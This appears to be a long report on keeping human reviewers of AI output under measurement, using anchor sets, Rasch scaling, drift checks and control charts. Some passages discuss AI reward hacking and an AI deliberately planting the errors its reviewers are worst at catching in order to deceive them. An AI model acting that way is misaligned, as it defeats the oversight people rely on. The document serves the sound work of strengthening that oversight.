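*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared randomly chosen American veterans' hospitals that received AI devices with others that did not. It shows that a large organisation can introduce AI in this way. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an accompanying editorial warned that such devices could become a crutch for trainees and hide gaps in their skill until someone removed the devices. But the study did not test whether doctors with the devices had become worse at working without them. No published study appears to have combined repeated unassisted tests with a staggered start for people who oversee AI.

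## Telling a change in the reviewers from a change in the errors

Suppose a laboratory tests its reviewers every year with planted errors modelled on the mistakes of its newest AI system, and their catch rate falls from 70% to 58%. The reviewers may have become worse, or the mistakes may have become harder to spot. School testing programmes have the same problem when they compare a new exam's results with last year's, and they solve it by repeating some of the questions.

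### Two sets of planted errors

A laboratory can copy this solution by using two sets of planted errors in each wave, or round of testing. It keeps one set, the anchor set, secret and unchanged, so a change in that set's catch rate points to a change in the reviewers. It updates the other, the current set, each wave to match the errors the latest AI systems make.

| Catch rate on anchor set | Catch rate on current set | Most likely explanation |
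|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falling | The AI's errors have become harder to catch |
| Falling | Falling | Reviewers have lost skill or are making less effort |
| Rising | Steady | The anchor errors have leaked, or reviewers remember them |
| Steady | Steady | The test has detected no change |

If the anchor rate is steady and the current rate falls, reviewers are missing more of the AI's errors because the errors have become harder to catch. Both sets also need correct items, so that the laboratory can tell a loss of skill from a greater reluctance to flag anything.

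Random variation can make these patterns hard to tell apart. Suppose each set has 350 planted errors per wave, and the catch rate falls from 70% to 67% on the anchor set and from 70% to 60% on the current set. The current set's rate fell 7 points more, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also requires reviewers to treat both sets alike. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) advises exam designers to disguise a separate anchor section so that people try as hard on it as on the rest of the test. Reviewers could recognize old AI output if it imports an outdated software library or mentions a discontinued product. The laboratory could update such details if doing so didn't make the error easier or harder to find.

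### How shared items link two tests

ACT's *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods* (2013) explains that when different groups take different versions of a test, a small set of shared items can separate differences between the versions from differences between the groups. If this year's group does worse than last year's on the shared items, it is probably weaker. If it does as well on those but worse on the rest, the new items are probably harder.

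The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, turns this reasoning into numbers. Applied to reviewers, it gives the chance that a reviewer catches an error:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the reviewer's ability and b is the difficulty of the error, both measured in units called logits. If θ equals b, the chance is 50%. If θ is one logit higher than b, it is 73%. To go from a catch rate p back to logits, we can use θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p)).

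As a simplified example, suppose that all reviewers have the same ability and all errors in a set are equally difficult. We can set the difficulty of the anchor errors to 0, since only differences matter.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on anchor set | 70% | 60% |
| Catch rate on current set | 70% | 45% |
| Reviewers' ability (θ) | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Difficulty of current set (b) | 0 | 0.61 |

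The anchor set gives the reviewers' ability, θ, which is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, in the first wave and ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, in the second. In the second wave, they caught 45% of the current errors, so θ − b is ln(0.45 / 0.55), or −0.20, and b, the difficulty of those errors, is 0.61. Between the waves, the reviewers became worse at catching errors and the AI's errors became harder to catch.

The model can also estimate how the first year's reviewers would have done on the second year's errors. With θ at 0.85 and b at 0.61, they would have caught 56%. Of the 25-point fall on the current set, about 14 points therefore came from harder errors and 11 from weaker reviewers. (If we change the reviewers first and the errors second, the split is 15 and 10.)

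In practice, software estimates an ability for each reviewer and a difficulty for each error. The Rasch model assumes that errors differ only in difficulty, and Moses notes that it fits real test data less well than more complicated models. The model also can't distinguish greater skill from a greater tendency to flag, since a reviewer who starts flagging everything will get a higher ability estimate (θ).

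### When an anchor error becomes easier or harder

An anchor error can change in difficulty even if nobody edits it. *How much item drift is too much?* (O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an exam question about HIV. In 1986 it would have tested knowledge of an obscure topic in immunology, but by 1992 anyone who followed the news might have known the answer. Similarly, reviewers may become much better at spotting invented legal citations after a well-publicised court case.

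To detect this kind of drift, a testing programme estimates each item's difficulty again from new results and compares it with the old estimate. He (2022), in *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study*, used a measure called robust z to check a large American school test:

z = (D − median of D) / (0.74 × IQR of D)

D is the change in an item's difficulty, and IQR is the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the changes. The z statistic is based on the median and the IQR because a few extreme items barely affect them. Items with a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 need a closer look.

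Suppose a laboratory estimates difficulty separately in each of two waves, setting the average reviewer's ability to 0 both times. The typical anchor error appears 0.4 logits harder in the second wave, and the IQR of the changes is 0.3. One error appears 0.6 logits easier. Its z is (−0.6 − 0.4) / (0.74 × 0.3), or −4.5, so it has become much easier relative to the others and may have leaked.

The formula subtracts the median, so the 0.4-logit shift that the errors share doesn't count as drift and looks the same as a decline in the reviewers. For the same reason, if the whole anchor set leaked and every error became easier, the method would probably flag few of them, and the reviewers would appear to have improved. Buser and colleagues could not rule out familiarity with the images as an explanation for the rising scores at their airport.

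A laboratory can check whether reviewers have memorised the old errors by planting new ones of the same type. If reviewers catch new invented citations as often as the old ones, they have learned to check citations. If they catch only the old ones, they probably remember them.

He estimated new difficulties for about 9,700 questions, using an average of more than 200,000 responses each. Robust z flagged between 4.2% and 6.9% of the questions, depending on the subject. That share is a poor measure of drift, because the method flags about 5% of any set of changes that follows a bell curve, however large the changes are. The sizes of the changes are more informative. Many questions drifted somewhat, but about 80% moved by no more than 0.3 logits, a common rule of thumb for stability. The changes also nearly cancelled out, with an average of at most 0.06 logits in any subject.

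Few laboratories could measure drift precisely enough to use a 0.3-logit rule. An increase in difficulty of that size lowers a catch rate of 70% to 63%. If 35 reviewers judge an error in each of two waves, the change in its estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 0.5 logits, so the rule would mostly flag noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 would take more than 400 judgements of that error in each wave. Consistent with this problem, O'Neill and colleagues report that the American Board of Pediatrics, using a threshold of 0.6 logits, usually flagged 5% to 15% of anchor items in its largest exams, but 10% to 30% in specialist exams with far fewer candidates.

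Deleting every flagged error is risky. ACT's *Finding Stability* (2022) cites a study in which four detection methods flagged different items and led to noticeably different scores. It also cites simulations in which robust z wrongly flagged about 8% to 13% of stable items. Li's *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items* (2012) warns that removing drifted items can leave an anchor set that no longer resembles the test. A laboratory should decide how to handle flagged errors before it sees the results, and report the catch rate with and without them.

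### Changing the test by accident

A change in how people take a test can look like a change in ability. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US government uses to track school achievement, appeared to show a steep fall in reading between 1984 and 1986. Zwick (1992) attributes the fall partly to changes in the order and context of the questions. An official analysis quoted in Education Week (1990) drew the lesson that a measure should stay the same when it is used to measure change.

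For a laboratory, this means keeping the instructions, time limit, screen layout and position of each anchor error the same. In one of the code review experiments, changing only the instructions raised the catch rate severalfold.

Sometimes a laboratory has to change the test, for example when it replaces its review software. It can then run a bridge study, in which some people take the old version and others take the new one. NAEP did this in 2004 when it modernised its long-term reading and maths tests, and published results for both formats that year. A laboratory could randomly assign half its reviewers to each version of the software for one wave. If they caught 68% of anchor errors with the old software and 61% with the new, the estimated effect of the switch would be a drop of 7 points. The laboratory could then allow for that drop when comparing later waves with earlier ones.

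### How many planted errors a wave needs

The number of planted errors determines how small a decline the laboratory can detect. If a different sample of errors and reviewers provides the results in each wave, and every result is independent, the number needed per wave is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change that did not happen to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that did. For a fall from 70% to 60%, n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353. A fall from 70% to 65% would take about 1,370, nearly four times as many.

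Results from the same reviewer are not independent, because a careful reviewer tends to catch many errors and a careless one few. The intra-reviewer correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if reviewers' results are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. When each reviewer judges m planted errors, the laboratory has to multiply the number of errors by the design effect:

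design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The laboratory then needs about 690 planted errors per wave, and therefore 35 reviewers.

Giving each reviewer more errors has a limited benefit. With 40 errors each, the design effect rises to 2.95, and the laboratory needs 27 reviewers and 1,080 judgements. Even with unlimited errors per reviewer, it would need 18 reviewers. These figures apply when the reviewers are a sample from a much larger pool. If a team has only 12 reviewers, the laboratory can test all of them in both waves and ask whether those 12 people have changed.

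A laboratory needs even more errors to tell whether the catch rate fell further on the current set than on the anchor set. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two declines would take about 680 errors in each set per wave if all results were independent.

### Why a few errors judged many times are not enough

The 690 results should come from many different errors. If 35 reviewers all judge the same 20 errors, the laboratory has 700 results, but they cover only 20 errors, which may be unusually easy or hard.

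Suppose that catch rates vary between errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that a laboratory writes 10 new errors for each wave. Random variation in which errors are chosen gives the difference between two waves a standard error of about 9 points. Adding reviewers does not reduce it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point decline, the laboratory would need at least 63 different errors per wave, even with unlimited reviewers.

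Reusing the same errors removes most of this problem, because an unusually hard error is hard in both waves. But each error's catch rate may also drift by its own random amount. If those drifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, an anchor set of 20 errors still leaves a standard error of about 2.2 points in the average change, and a set of 80 leaves about 1.1.

School testers call this uncertainty "linking error". According to *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024), the OECD regularly reports it for PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, alongside the error from sampling pupils. The OECD also requires enough common questions whose measurement properties stay the same over time. Moses gives the traditional minimum for an anchor as 20 items or 20% of the test, and recommends that it cover the same content at a similar average difficulty. Ricker and von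 Davier found in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results* (2007) that shorter anchors tended to produce more bias. Twenty anchor errors are probably too few for a laboratory trying to detect a change of a few percentage points.

### When the reviewers change

A steady average can hide a decline among the people who stay. Suppose that a pool of 100 reviewers catches 70% of anchor errors. A year later, 40 of them have left. The 60 who stayed have fallen from 70% to 64%, but the 40 newcomers catch 79%. The average is still 70%:

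0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 79% = 70%

The laboratory's users are as well protected as before, at least against errors like those in the anchor set. But if something about the job is making reviewers worse at catching errors, the newcomers may decline too, and the laboratory can't count on hiring equally good replacements every year.

Turnover can also hide an improvement. Beaton and Chromy (2010), in *NAEP Trends*, found that the average maths score of American fourth-graders rose by 26.6 points between 1990 and 2009. Yet each of the four racial and ethnic groups in their analysis gained more, between 27.2 and 34.8 points. The overall gain was smaller because groups with lower average scores grew as a share of pupils.

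Beaton and Chromy corrected for this by keeping each group's share at its 1990 level:

standardised average = sum of (first-year share × this year's average) over all groups

This gave a gain of 29.3 points. A laboratory could apply the same formula to groups of reviewers with different amounts of experience. Suppose experienced reviewers make up 80% of the pool and catch 75% of errors, while new ones catch 60%, so the pool's catch rate is 72%. The next year, the two groups catch 76% and 62%, but each makes up half the pool. The catch rate falls to 69%, while the standardised rate, which keeps the first year's mix of reviewers, rises to 73.2%. The laboratory should report both, because the first gives the share of errors the pool now catches and the second shows whether reviewers with the same level of experience have improved on average.

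### Following the same people or sampling afresh

Testing the same reviewers in every wave makes a change in them easier to detect, because stable differences between reviewers cancel out. If r is the correlation between reviewers' true catch rates in the two waves, the design effect falls by m × ρ × r. With 20 errors per reviewer (m = 20), a ρ of 0.05 and an r of 0.8, it falls from 1.95 to 1.15, and the laboratory needs 21 reviewers instead of 35.

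A fixed group of reviewers becomes less representative as newcomers join the pool. Its members also gain practice and may remember the anchor errors. A new random sample in each wave represents the current pool but can't show whether individuals are improving or declining. NAEP draws a new sample of pupils each time and warns against using its long-term results to infer how a particular cohort has developed.

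A laboratory with 100 reviewers could avoid the choice by testing all of them and reporting results for returning and new reviewers separately. One with more reviewers could keep half its sample from one wave to the next and replace the other half.

To reduce the risk that reviewers remember the anchor errors, the laboratory could divide the errors into halves A and B. Half the reviewers would get A in the first wave and B in the second, and the others would get them in the opposite order. Both waves would then include all the anchor errors, but no reviewer would see the same error twice. In the third wave, reviewers would have to repeat the half they saw in the first, unless the laboratory had divided the set into more parts.

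### Noticing a decline between waves

A laboratory that tests its reviewers once a year could take nearly a year to notice a sudden decline. If it also plants a few errors in ordinary work every week, it can track the results on a control chart, which factories use to detect when a process has changed.

Suppose the laboratory plants 50 errors a week, one for each of 50 reviewers, and they normally catch 70%, or 35. A simple control chart signals a problem when a result is more than three standard errors below normal, which means 25 catches or fewer. Chance alone would produce such a week about once in eight years. But if the true catch rate fell to 60%, the laboratory would wait about ten weeks, on average, for a signal.

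A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, usually notices a moderate, lasting decline sooner because it adds up small shortfalls. It compares each week's catches, x, with a value halfway between the normal 35 and the 30 expected after a decline to 60%:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + 32.5 − x)

S starts at 0, and the chart signals when S exceeds a threshold, such as 10. If reviewers catch 31, 29, 33, 27 and 30 errors in five successive weeks, S is 1.5, 5, 4.5, 10 and 12.5, so the chart signals in the fifth week. None of those weeks would have triggered the simple chart.

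The choice of threshold trades speed against false signals. The figures below are approximate averages for the example.

| Threshold for S | Wait for a signal after a fall to 60% | Time between false signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 weeks | 1 year |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 9 years |

A low threshold makes sense if the laboratory can respond easily, for example by running an extra test. But if each signal stops a product release, managers may start to ignore the signals after several false ones.

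These figures assume that the errors are equally hard on average from week to week, which the laboratory could arrange by drawing them at random from a large bank prepared in advance. It should not use the anchor set every week, because reviewers would soon get to know it. The chart does not show the cause of a decline, so after a signal the laboratory would need to test reviewers on the anchor set and check whether their workload or software had changed.

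### When the anchor set goes out of date

A fixed test can miss real changes in skills that it barely covers. Since the 1990s, NAEP has run an old test that changes little and a newer one that follows what schools teach. Beaton and Chromy put the two on the same scale and found that elementary school maths scores rose by 0.78 points a year on the old test and 1.48 on the newer one. In *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, Shepard (2022) argues that the old test alone could not have detected the larger gains. Experts rated 56% of its fourth-grade maths questions as simple recall, compared with 45% on the newer test. However, the tests also differed in other ways, such as whether they sampled pupils by age or by grade. Their reading trends did not differ significantly.

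For AI oversight, the worse danger is that the anchor set fails to show a decline. Suppose it consists of invented citations and simple coding mistakes from an AI system that the laboratory replaced three years ago. Reviewers still catch 70% of them. The newest AI almost never makes those mistakes, but it sometimes draws a wrong conclusion from a long and otherwise sound experiment, and reviewers catch only 20% of those errors. The steady anchor score is correct, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about how well people can oversee the AI they now work with.

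The current set should reveal this problem if it includes the new kinds of error. But the Rasch model cannot fully correct the comparison with earlier years, because it places all errors on one scale of difficulty, and checking a citation and judging an experiment may be different skills. Reviewers could improve at one and get worse at the other, so the laboratory should also report catch rates by type of error.

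Shepard recommends frequent small revisions to a test, arguing that comparisons over short periods matter more than comparisons over many decades. The international school tests TIMSS and PIRLS work similarly. According to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, each round shares 60% of its questions with the next. A laboratory could likewise replace part of its anchor set in each wave, as long as it kept enough errors to link one wave to the next.

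Uncertainty builds up over a chain of links, however. If each link between neighbouring waves has an independent standard error of 2 points, a comparison across five links has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Keeping some of the same errors in every wave also allows a direct comparison with the first wave. Linking several waves jointly may help too. In simulations with drifting items, *A comparison of linking methods for longitudinal designs* (2025) found the least bias when one method linked all three time points jointly.

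A laboratory could decide when an anchor set is too old by recording what share of the AI's recently discovered errors belongs to types in the set. If that share drops from 80% to 10%, continuing the series has little value. The laboratory should then introduce a new anchor set, use both sets for one wave, and tell readers that scores before and after the change are based on different kinds of error.

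## A testing programme for an AI laboratory

To compare its reviewers from year to year, a laboratory needs a steady supply of test errors and a safe way to put them into ordinary work.

### The life of one test error

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method raised a model's score on 1,000 questions from 61% to 66%. The new model ran out of time on 80 questions, and the agent's script dropped them, so the 66% is 607 right answers out of 920. If the 80 questions count as wrong, the score is 60.7% and the method did not improve it. A colleague discovers the mistake, and the laboratory decides to turn it into a test.

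The laboratory must first define the review task, since "check the agent's work" is too vague to score. A usable definition states what the reviewer has to decide (here, whether the results support the conclusion), which files they can open, how long they normally have and what they can do if they find a problem. Gaube and colleagues list the interventions available to the reviewer as one of the factors that make error detection effective.

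The laboratory then collects the report, script and logs exactly as a reviewer would see them, and confirms the error. A second expert could rerun the analysis without knowing what the first one suspects. For code, the best evidence is usually a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the correct one. *AnyPoC* (2026) uses AI to produce such demonstrations for bugs that other AI systems report, because people cannot keep up with checking the reports. But it lists reward hacking as a difficulty, meaning that an AI may produce a demonstration that looks convincing but proves nothing.

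A failed test does not always mean there is a real error. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs were sound and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the errors the models seemed to miss. Mistakes in the answer key distort results most when reviewers are good, because good reviewers miss few real errors and rightly approve sound work that is labelled faulty. A laboratory should therefore recheck any planted error that nearly every reviewer misses.

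Next, the laboratory inserts the report into the review queue on a random day, under the name of the agent that would normally have written it. Reviewers know that the programme exists but not which items belong to it. The report should go only to people who normally review such work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each task but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge they needed. If a laboratory gave its test errors to people without the relevant knowledge, it could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had lost skill.

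The laboratory must withdraw each planted error before anyone relies on it. It can keep a register of planted items, hidden from reviewers, and have its software block anything on the register from being merged, run or published, even if a reviewer approves it. A false research result is harder to withdraw than a bug, because a reviewer may mention it to a colleague or another AI agent may read the file and build on it. The laboratory should keep such files away from other agents and promptly tell everyone who approved the result that it was false. Telling them reveals the test, so research results are poor candidates for the secret anchor set. Bugs in routine code changes are better candidates, because the laboratory can remove them without the reviewer learning that they were tests.

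The laboratory should score both whether the reviewer stopped the report and whether they named the dropped questions. In Mahmud's study, the weakest model rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

A debrief shows reviewers what they missed and may help them improve. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) tested several standard ways to improve the work of people who draw boxes around objects in images. The only method that helped was giving them test questions with regular feedback on their accuracy. But a debrief also reveals the test error, so the laboratory should discuss errors from the current set, on the same schedule every year, and say nothing about the anchor set.

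Finally, the laboratory retires the error once every reviewer has seen it, or earlier if somebody recognises it or its details leak. It should also remove an error from the current set when its AI systems no longer make that kind of mistake.

### Four sources of errors

No single source provides errors that are realistic, cheap and varied enough to test everything reviewers do.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Main weakness |
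|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors that someone discovered later | High | Low to collect, moderate to confirm | Harder than average, because reviewers missed them once |
| Errors by earlier AI models | High for those models | Low | May no longer resemble current errors |
| Errors written by experts | Depends on the expert | High | Limited to what experts think of |
| Errors generated by AI | Depends on the method | Low to make, moderate to confirm | Often simpler than accidental errors |

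If the laboratory tests reviewers on natural errors, it should include errors that reviewers caught the first time as well as those that escaped, because the escaped errors tend to be harder. Suppose an AI makes 50 easy errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which they catch 30%. They catch 60 errors in all, and 35 of the 40 that escape are hard. If the laboratory builds its test from only those 40, equally good reviewers who have not seen them will catch about 38%, rather than 60%.

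Errors that an AI produces on request can be too easy to catch. Mahmud compared real bugs made by AI models with artificial ones, each made by automatically changing one operation in a correct design. On the same 42 designs, the 12 AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Human reviewers may find different bugs hard, but a changed operation probably stands out to them too, whereas a real bug sits in code that otherwise looks right.

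A laboratory can get more realistic errors by giving an AI ordinary work and collecting the mistakes it makes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent to add features to existing software and kept the cases where it accidentally broke the software's tests. They also told the same agent to insert bugs on purpose. The accidental bugs were more varied and closer in type to those in real projects. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of the accidental bugs and 55% of the deliberate ones, and GPT-5 fixed 53% and 68%. The older GPT-4o, however, fixed more of the accidental bugs than the deliberate ones.

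Those figures measure how hard the bugs were to fix, not to notice. The accidental bugs also came with much larger changes, averaging 4.2 files compared with 1.3, which may explain part of the difference. Every bug broke an existing test, so automated testing would normally stop it before a person reviewed the code. To test human reviewers, the laboratory would need to hold back some automated tests and use bugs that only those tests detect.

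Another method is to train AI models on real bug fixes in reverse, as *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) did, so that they learn to turn correct code into faulty code. People preferred these bugs to those from an AI simply told to modify code, and the resulting tasks were nearly as hard as ones designed by experts.

Experts are still the best source of rare but severe errors, since a laboratory can't wait for its AI to make enough of them. For the current set, the laboratory could rely mainly on accidental errors by its newest AI and pay experts to create the kinds that are missing. It should keep the proportion of errors from each source fixed or report results for each source separately.

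### Omissions, correct items and severity

The dropped questions in the example are an omission, and a reviewer has to notice that there are 920 answers instead of 1,000. Other omissions could be a missing control experiment or a missing check on who may delete a file. The laboratory should count a missing item as an omission only if a written rule or the task itself required it. Mahmud found that AI reviewers often rejected correct designs for breaking requirements that were not in the specification, and people may do the same.

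Each faulty item should have a corrected version that goes to different reviewers. In the example, the corrected version would have the 80 questions counted as wrong and the conclusion changed to say that the method made no difference. Such pairs can reveal differences between reviewers that faulty items alone would not show. In Mahmud's study, 11 of the 12 models missed no more than 3.5% of the faulty designs but rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

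A laboratory also needs to grade severity, because reviewers could get better at catching trivial errors and worse at catching dangerous ones. Suppose half the planted errors are minor, a third are serious and a sixth are critical, and reviewers catch 60% of each. A year later, they catch 70% of the minor errors, 60% of the serious ones and 30% of the critical ones. The overall catch rate is still 60%:

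0.5 × 70% + 0.333 × 60% + 0.167 × 30% ≈ 60%

The laboratory should grade each error before the test, based on what would happen if the error got through. If it grades them afterwards, an error that everyone missed may seem more excusable than it was.

### Sixty reviewers for half a year

Suppose a laboratory has 60 reviewers who each check 200 items a week, and 2% of the items contain a planted error. Each reviewer receives four planted errors a week, or 104 over 26 weeks, and all 60 together produce 6,240 results in that time.

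If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, a catch rate measured from 104 results has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. With roughly that many results, the airport's individual scores at first had a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a conversation about training but not for a decision about someone's job. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of items a worker labels. That gives 72 questions for 5,200 items, but the rule is meant for estimating the quality of individual workers rather than detecting changes over time.

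The laboratory can show the same error to several reviewers, so it needs fewer than 6,240 different errors. The table is based on the assumptions that each error takes three hours to prepare and confirm, and that catch rates vary between errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Reviewers who see each error | Different errors needed | Preparation | Standard error of the pool's catch rate |
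|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,240 | 18,720 hours | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 624 | 1,872 hours | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 312 | 936 hours | 1.3 points |
| 60 | 104 | 312 hours | 2.0 points |

Showing each error to 20 reviewers is a reasonable compromise. Preparation takes 36 hours a week, about one full-time job. The laboratory could usually detect a change of about 5 points between two half-years, even if all the errors in the second were new.

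The laboratory can halve the number of new errors it needs by using each error for two half-years. In the first half-year, 20 reviewers see the faulty version and another 20 see the corrected version. In the second, the remaining 20 reviewers see the faulty version, and the laboratory then retires the error. Each reviewer sees the case exactly once. Once the programme is running, the laboratory needs 156 new errors per half-year, or six a week.

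The corrected twins give each reviewer another 52 test items per half-year, so tests make up 3% of the work. The tests take the time of nearly two full-time reviewers, which may well cost more than preparing the errors. Anchor errors have to remain usable for longer. If only six reviewers see an anchor error in each half-year, it can be used for five years before anyone sees it twice, provided that nobody talks about it.

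### Output that nobody reviews

Even excellent reviewers cannot catch errors in output they never see. The share of errors that review stops is the product of two figures:

share of errors stopped = share of output reviewed × catch rate on reviewed output

The 60 reviewers check 12,000 items a week. If the laboratory's AI produces 20,000 items a week, they review 60% of its output. If they catch 60% of the errors in the items they check, they stop 36% of all its errors. Suppose a year later the AI produces 40,000 items a week and the reviewers' catch rate has risen to 70%. They now review only 30% of the output and stop 21% of the errors.

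A better AI may not make up for the difference. If 5% of its outputs contained an error in the first year, 640 of the 1,000 weekly errors got through. If it then halves its error rate to 2.5%, it still makes 1,000 errors a week because it produces twice as much. Of these, 790 get through, so more errors reach users even though both the AI and the reviewers have improved.

Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long. Naito calculates that if the total review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays the point when it runs out by only 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much people submit, but a laboratory can limit how much its own AI produces, or at least how much of that output it uses without review.

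The formula assumes that reviewed and unreviewed outputs contain errors equally often, but a sensible laboratory would send its riskiest work to reviewers. If the 30% of outputs that they review contains 70% of the errors, a catch rate of 70% stops 49% of all errors, not the 21% that the formula gives. To estimate the share of errors in the reviewed work, the laboratory would need to audit a random sample of the unreviewed outputs. If a reviewer approved an item without opening it, the laboratory can count the item as unreviewed or as a missed error, but not as both.

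### Testing with and without AI help

If reviewers normally use an AI tool that points out suspected errors, the assisted catch rate shows how well the reviewers and the tool together protect users. The laboratory also needs to know how many errors reviewers catch without the tool. To measure this, it could choose one shift in ten at random and hold back the tool's comments on every item until the reviewer has reached a decision. If it switched off the tool only for planted errors, reviewers would soon work out that the tool's absence meant the item was planted.

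In the example, about 624 planted errors per half-year would fall in those shifts, enough to estimate the unassisted catch rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Users would lose little protection, because the tool would still check each item before release.

These shifts also show what the tool catches alone and what it would add to an independent human check. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors unaided, the tool catches 70%, and the two together catch 85%. If reviewers catch only 72% on ordinary days, when they see the tool's comments first, they add very little to what the tool catches alone. The laboratory might protect users better by asking reviewers to decide before they read the comments, although reviewers would still have to sort out the tool's false alarms.

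The laboratory should record the tool's version and settings in every wave. For three of the models in Mahmud's study, asking for the reason before the verdict instead of after it raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. A small change like that could alter the assisted catch rate even if the reviewers and the underlying model stayed the same.

### Controlled tests and later counts of defects

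Chan and colleagues propose two measurements that would complement these tests. One is a controlled experiment on how often a company's oversight catches an AI instructed to undermine research. They rate its feasibility as low to moderate, because the company needs a sealed-off copy of its working environment and a way to log what happens there. The copy may be unrealistic, and the experiment measures what overseers can catch rather than what they do catch in daily work.

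Testing reviewers on an AI's accidental errors can't replace an experiment with deliberate ones. Some accidental errors are easy to catch, but an AI trying to deceive its reviewers could choose the kind they are worst at catching. Reviewers who catch 60% of accidental errors might then catch only 30% of deliberate ones. The lowest catch rate for any type of error is therefore more relevant to deception than the average. Even that rate may be too optimistic, because the AI could use a type of error that nobody has tested.

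Ordinary planted errors are still useful despite this objection. Accidental mistakes can do serious harm, and reviewers who miss most accidental errors of some type will probably miss deliberate ones of the same type. But a laboratory should not present a high catch rate for accidental errors as evidence that its reviewers would notice deception.

The other proposal is to count defects afterwards. A company would take random samples of AI-generated code changes, data analyses and records of how someone monitored a training run. For each output, it would record the kind of human review, how much AI helped, what defects people found, when they found them and how severe the defects were. It would then report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find, by severity and level of review.

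The great advantage of this measure is that the defects occur naturally. Chan and colleagues again rate feasibility as low to moderate, and they expect this measure to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. People may disagree about what counts as a defect, many outputs are partly human-written, and existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI ones. Companies may also mean different things by "review", from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

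Comparing defect rates across levels of review can mislead. If a laboratory reviews its riskiest code most thoroughly, that code may still have more defects than code that people only skimmed. Randomly selecting some routine outputs for detailed review would allow a fairer comparison.

Errors that escape review also take time to surface. Suppose 100 escape each year, and people discover 50 within six months of release and 80 within two years. A report that counts 80 for older outputs and 50 for recent ones will seem to show an improvement. The laboratory should instead count only the errors found within the same period after each release, such as six months.

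### Errors that no expert can confirm

The hardest errors to test for are those that no available expert can confidently recognise. These errors may become more important as AI systems do harder research. A test made only of errors that experts can confirm would then cover less and less of the reviewers' work.

Some of these errors become clear later, so the laboratory can save reviewers' decisions about an AI's analyses and score them once larger experiments have settled the questions. It should choose which analyses to check at random, since checking only the suspicious ones would miss the errors that nobody suspected. Repeating analyses can be expensive, so the numbers may be small. If the laboratory repeats 50 analyses and finds that 10 were wrong, and reviewers had objected to three of those 10, the catch rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The result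 also measures how well reviewers caught errors when they made the decisions, perhaps a year earlier.

In mathematics and some software, an AI can write a proof in a formal language so that a small program can verify every step, even if no reviewer could follow the proof. People still have to check whether the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose an AI proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items. To test reviewers, a laboratory could plant faulty statements like this one and confirm each error with a counterexample, even if the proof is thousands of lines long.

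Much research has no such check, and experts may disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. They then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, scored one at least two points higher than the other and was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, limited to the 50 pairs in which the same other researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%.

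The study shows how much depends on selecting the cases, although it asked researchers to judge which proposal was better, not to find errors. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about pairs of proposals only 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 68% of judgements made with strong confidence, but only 49% of all judgements. Discussion alone therefore did not produce a reliable answer key. AI could not supply one either, since the best model in the study matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time.

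The researchers in *TASTE* may have needed more time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the paper's schedule of 90 minutes of individual work and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. Ten minutes may be realistic for a reviewer with a long queue, but it is too little for someone deciding the right answer.

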